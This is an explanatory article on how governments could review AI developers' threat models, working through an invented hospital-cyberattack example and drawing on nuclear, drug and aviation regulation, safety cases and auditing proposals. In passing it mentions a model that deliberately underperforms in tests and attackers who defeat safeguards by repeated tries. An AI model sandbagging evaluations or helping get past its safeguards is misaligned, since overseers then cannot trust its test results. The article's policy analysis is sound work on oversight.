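A result like that can show reviewers that a threat model relies too heavily on a safeguard. But testing the AI model doesn't reveal whether the developer has left a scenario out of the threat model, and neither institute can block a release under these agreements.

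President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break any law by ignoring its auditor.

### Has any government rejected a threat model?

No government was publicly known to have rejected a developer's threat model under these arrangements when Hardwareluxx reported on the EU's inquiries in autumn 2026. The Commission had asked for information but had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty. California can fine a developer but can't reject its analysis. New York's law and the Illinois audits had not yet begun, and the British and American institutes had no power to reject anything.

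The AI Office may have told a developer privately that its threat model was weak. It doesn't have to publish its assessments, so outsiders might never learn of such an objection, whereas anyone can read the NRC's letter to Oklo. The AI Office's powers were also less than three months old, and the NRC took far longer than that to turn Oklo down.

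## Which review methods would work on an AI threat model?

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's threat model, but it still has to decide how to judge one. Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems (all the figures here are invented). The developer's threat model covers people with little hacking skill who try to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer assumes they make 2,000 attempts a year and that 0.5% of these, or ten, succeed without AI. It expects the model to double the success rate, which would add ten successes, and its safeguards to block 90% of those. So it predicts one extra successful attack a year.

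If the model made attackers five times as successful instead of twice, it would add 40 successful attacks a year before safeguards and four after them. If it only doubled their success but the safeguards blocked 60% of the added attacks instead of 90%, four a year would also get through. If the developer was wrong about both, there would be 16 extra successful attacks a year. The table includes these errors and two others.

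| What the developer got wrong | Extra successful attacks a year | Review most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | |
| The model makes attackers five times as successful | 4 | Government trials with volunteers |
| The safeguards block only 60% of the gain | 4 | Government attacks on the safeguards, or test transcripts |
| Both of these | 16 | Both kinds of test |
| The model also attracts new attackers, who make 1,000 more attempts | 6.5 | A panel of outside experts |
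| Someone finds a trick that defeats the safeguards for a month | 1.75 | Monitoring after release |

### Would FDA-style approval suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of the FDA's deadlines, has also considered whether its methods would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the FDA's approach as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The veto gives companies a reason to run more tests, and to run them the way the regulator wants. Drug companies also try to stay on good terms with the FDA because their profits depend on drugs it has yet to approve. AI developers replace their products faster than drug companies do, so a veto should influence them at least as much.

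AI lacks other conditions that drug review relies on. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. The agency also knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and people can modify a model after its developer has tested it. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of indicators may be the greatest obstacle. They also doubt that a regulator could enforce strict tests and restrictions on release.

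An analyst may be able to list the possible harms without knowing how likely each one is, as with the hospital attacks. The problem is worse if nobody has thought of the most serious harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers who attack an AI model also tend to look for the dangers they have already imagined.

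Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The US government could remove drugs from sale from 1906, but it began reviewing most drugs before sale only in the 1930s and didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. Lighter AI rules could likewise come first and teach a regulator what to test for. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that starting this way is a poor plan if the first serious accident is a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

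Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found those about domestic safety rules quite optimistic. Some propose that developers show that risks stay below limits set in advance, and that an outside agency with deep technical knowledge oversee them. Hatz also lists large differences between the two fields, including the speed of AI development, the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of agreement about the risks, but argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from working out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI.

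### Published criteria or a safety case?

The NRC can use a limit of 2,200°F because experiments have shown how hot fuel cladding can get before it fails. Nobody can yet translate a score on an AI test into a number of attacks on hospitals. A regulator could instead limit the predicted harm, say to two extra attacks a year, but the developer would pass with its estimate of one even if the true figure was 16. The regulator could make it harder to pass with a low estimate by requiring the pessimistic end of the range for each assumption, as the NRC has proposed for the frequency of reactor accidents. A developer that couldn't rule out a fivefold increase would have to assume it, and would fail because its estimate would be four extra attacks a year.

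Criteria for testing methods are easier to write. A regulator could require testers to attack the version the developer will release, and to keep trying for a set number of hours. A figure of 90% would then mean the same thing for every developer, though someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases over fixed rules for deciding whether the most advanced models are safe enough. Rules are public and easy to check, but they go out of date and give developers little reason to do more than the minimum. A safety case leaves the choice of methods to the developer, which Buhl and colleagues think suits an industry with a few rich companies and fast-changing products. Regulators could later turn the best practices into rules for models that are no longer at the frontier.

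In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that its model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expect this argument to fail as models improve. It already fails in the hospital example, because the developer admits that its model would double attackers' success. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, and Buhl and colleagues concede that no well-established methods exist for supporting that kind of argument.

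Some specialists in safety assurance think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the method behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model by arguing that its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test their work, but they also rely on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues would expect a developer to record hazards from the start and explain what it did about them. For the hospital model, that might include removing examples of attacks from the training data.

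They also criticise a published outline of a safety case for giving evidence that a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim. The hospital developer would make the same mistake if it reported that testers failed 90% of the time but didn't explain why those testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

The two groups agree on more than this criticism suggests. Both say that developers should start a safety case during development and keep it up to date after release, although Feakins and colleagues think Buhl and colleagues cover this too briefly. Feakins and colleagues, in turn, expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. But they point out that the safety case's record in nuclear power and aviation is no reason to trust an AI safety case if the developer has left out the practices behind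 that record.

### Repeating the developer's tests

Confirmatory analysis works for the NRC because the agency has its own computer programs and people who know how to use them. An AI regulator would need similar staff, but with access to a model, they could run the real product thousands of times, whereas NRC engineers can't break a pipe in a working reactor to see what happens.

The easiest assumption to check would be that the safeguards block 90% of the gain. The developer's testers may have tried once each and failed 90% of the time, but real attackers keep trying. If each new try has the same one-in-ten chance of getting through, 41% of attackers will succeed within five tries, and the safeguards will stop only 59%. Government testers could discover this in a few days by making more attempts than the company's testers did. They would need to repeat the tests regularly, because attackers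 get better with time.

The doubling in the success rate is harder to check. Officials could ask volunteers to attack a copy of a hospital's network, and give half of them the model with its safeguards switched off. But if only 0.5% of people succeed without help, the trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

A smaller trial could test one stage of the attack. If 30% of people completed that stage without the model and 60% with it, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Cancer researchers make a similar compromise when they measure tumour growth instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But it would be hard to estimate the effect on the whole attack from one stage. If the model doubled the chance of success at each of three separate stages, the whole attack would be eight times as likely to succeed.

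Officials may also underestimate a model that deliberately does badly in tests. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases may increasingly need evidence about how models work internally, but even developers don't yet understand their models well enough to provide it.

### Reading the transcripts

The FDA can check a drug trial because it knows about the trial in advance and can see each patient's records. AI developers could easily keep equally good records, since a computer can save every word of a test. But a developer that doesn't have to announce its tests can run one ten times and report the best result. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers may not document some of their internal tests. A regulator could require developers to register important tests in advance and keep all the results.

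A reviewer who had the transcripts could check which attempts the developer had counted as blocked. For example, the developer might count 90 of 100 attempts as blocked because the model refused to write a complete attack. If 15 of those 90 answers still contained enough help, the safeguards would have stopped only 75 attempts, and the estimate would rise from one extra attack a year to 2.5.

### Company staff, private auditors or officials?

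Few AI tests are yet as routine and easy to check as the bracket calculations that the FAA leaves to manufacturers' engineers. A developer's employees could certify that they had tested the version the company was about to release, because an inspector could confirm this from the records. They shouldn't make the final judgment on whether the model doubles attackers' success or multiplies it by five, since their employer benefits from the lower figure.

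*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors do much of the checking. They would see how a model works internally, read company records and interview staff. They could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would examine the whole company, because a model can also cause harm when only its developer is using it.

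Their reports would state one of four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best checks that outsiders do now, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the next level soon. The top two aren't feasible yet, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Until then, an auditor may miss a test result that a developer has hidden. FirstEnergy also misled the NRC about Davis-Besse, but few people would conclude that the NRC should stop inspecting reactors.

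To stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues would require standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want other ways of paying auditors, and a supervisory body like the one for accountants who audit American public companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits.

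Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, would give governments a larger role. They studied nine auditing systems, mostly American, and found that public bodies do more of the work when information is sensitive, checking is expensive, risks are uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. All four conditions apply to advanced AI, so they recommend that officials take part directly in the most important safety tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review management and security, and run simpler tests that don't require such access. The United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

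Stein and colleagues looked at who does the auditing in each industry, not at how well it works, so their study is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, but manufacturers' employees make many of the FAA's findings, and the agency knew too little about the 737 MAX's flight controls.

Governments may not be able to hire enough good people. Brundage and colleagues don't want to depend entirely on governments having the expertise and speed. Stein and colleagues think officials can build expertise by doing audits themselves, partly funded by industry fees. For the hospital model, officials should at least be able to check the doubling and the 90% themselves, since the safety of people outside the company depends on both. A private auditor could confirm that the developer kept complete records and tested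 the right version.

### What an outside panel could add

Outside experts are most useful where the company and the agency both lack knowledge. In the hospital threat model, that is probably the figure of 2,000 attempts, which no test of the AI model can check. Police officers, insurers and hospital security staff know more about who attacks hospitals, so they could question that figure.

They might also ask whether people who would never have tried an attack without the model would try one with it. If these people made another 1,000 attempts and 0.55% succeeded despite the safeguards, there would be 5.5 attacks on top of the one the developer predicted, or 6.5 in total. Hospital logs and insurance claims from before and after similar models were released would provide some evidence, although hospitals probably miss many failed attempts.

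Carpenter (2024) suggested in an early draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that imagining possible harms may be at least as important as estimating their probabilities. An outside panel is well suited to imagining harms, but it can always imagine a worse one. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrifying scenario doesn't by itself justify the strictest response. The regulator would still have to decide which of the panel's scenarios deserve a test.

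The panel could discuss methods of attack in private, to avoid helping attackers, and discuss the number of attackers in public. It should also hear from some people with industry ties, even if they can't vote, because otherwise it might have no one who understands the model.

### Changes and powers after release

A regulator can review changes to a product only if it knows exactly what it approved and which changes matter. This is difficult with AI because developers adjust their models after release, and customers connect them to other software or train them further. Under a rule like the NRC's 10 CFR 50.59, the developer would decide whether a change was important enough to report.

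Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to specify when it stops being valid. Their sample case allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model and for further training with a limited amount of computing power. The developer would need a new safety case once it had used up either allowance. Brundage and colleagues would similarly treat an audit's findings as out of date when a main assumption stopped being true. They would combine automatic monitoring with occasional deeper reviews, and add reviews after serious incidents or major releases.

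This is better than asking whether a change looks large, because a small change can undermine an important assumption. The regulator in the hospital example could require a new review if tests showed that the model more than doubled attackers' success, or that more than one attempt in ten got past the safeguards. But a developer might stop running these tests, so the rule would also have to specify how often the developer must repeat them.

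The power to restrict a product after approval is useful if the regulator hears about harm and the company can still change or withdraw the product. An AI model that runs only on the developer's computers is easier to control than a drug people already have at home, because the developer can change the model for everyone at once. Restrictions would still need to come quickly, because if a trick completely defeated the hospital model's safeguards, the model would cause about 0.8 extra attacks in one month, nearly as many as the developer had predicted for the year.

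Some developers let people download the whole model. Developers can't recall those copies, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. A reviewer should therefore assume that the safeguards block much less than 90%, perhaps nothing, and do most of the checking before release.

If a regulator approves a model on condition that the developer finishes some tests later, experience with drugs suggests that it shouldn't rely on the developer's promise alone. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI regulator could make permission to offer the model expire on a set date unless the developer had delivered the results.

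### The case against government review

One objection is that a review can make people feel safer than they are. Critics have said this about safety cases for years, because a good one is hard to write and check. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for reviews that merely approve what a company has written. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

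A regulator could reduce the danger of false reassurance by publishing how uncertain it is and what it didn't check. It might report that the hospital model would cause between one and 16 extra attacks a year, and that the range is this wide mainly because nobody knows how much the model helps attackers. That would be less reassuring than a certificate but more useful to a hospital. Without a review, the public would have only the developer's estimate of one extra attack a year, which could also make people feel safer than they are.

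Another objection is that the industry may capture its regulator. The agency would deal with a few powerful companies that know more than it does, and some of its staff might hope to work for them later. Buhl and colleagues note that reviewing a safety case takes judgement, which gives officials room to favour a company. Fixed rules don't remove the problem, because companies can lobby the people who write them. Waiting periods for departing staff and published reasons for decisions would help. Government tests would help more, because officials who have broken through the safeguards themselves don't have to rely on the company's view of how strong they are.

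Review also takes time and money. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways of getting developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. They judge that government-enforced standards would provide the most security but cost the industry the most, while self-regulation would provide the least security at the lowest cost. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is and whether companies have enough reason to deal with the danger themselves. Their subject is security standards, but reviews of threat models probably involve a similar trade-off.

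Delaying a model can also cause harm, as delaying a drug can. If the hospital model also helped defenders prevent 12 attacks a year, a two-month review would allow about two attacks that the model would have helped stop. The delay would be worth it if the reviewers found that the model would cause 16 attacks a year and the developer fixed the safeguards. If they only confirmed the estimate of one attack a year, the delay would just have added confidence in that estimate. Officials could save time by starting their tests during development and spending less time on models that can do little harm. The NRC similarly meets reactor companies before they apply.

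Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs. But they note that European drug regulation, once looser than America's, became stricter, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken safety rules. Developers would find it hard to hide the training of a very large model, because it needs huge data centres. But if training becomes much cheaper, a regulator may not know that a model exists until people are already using it.
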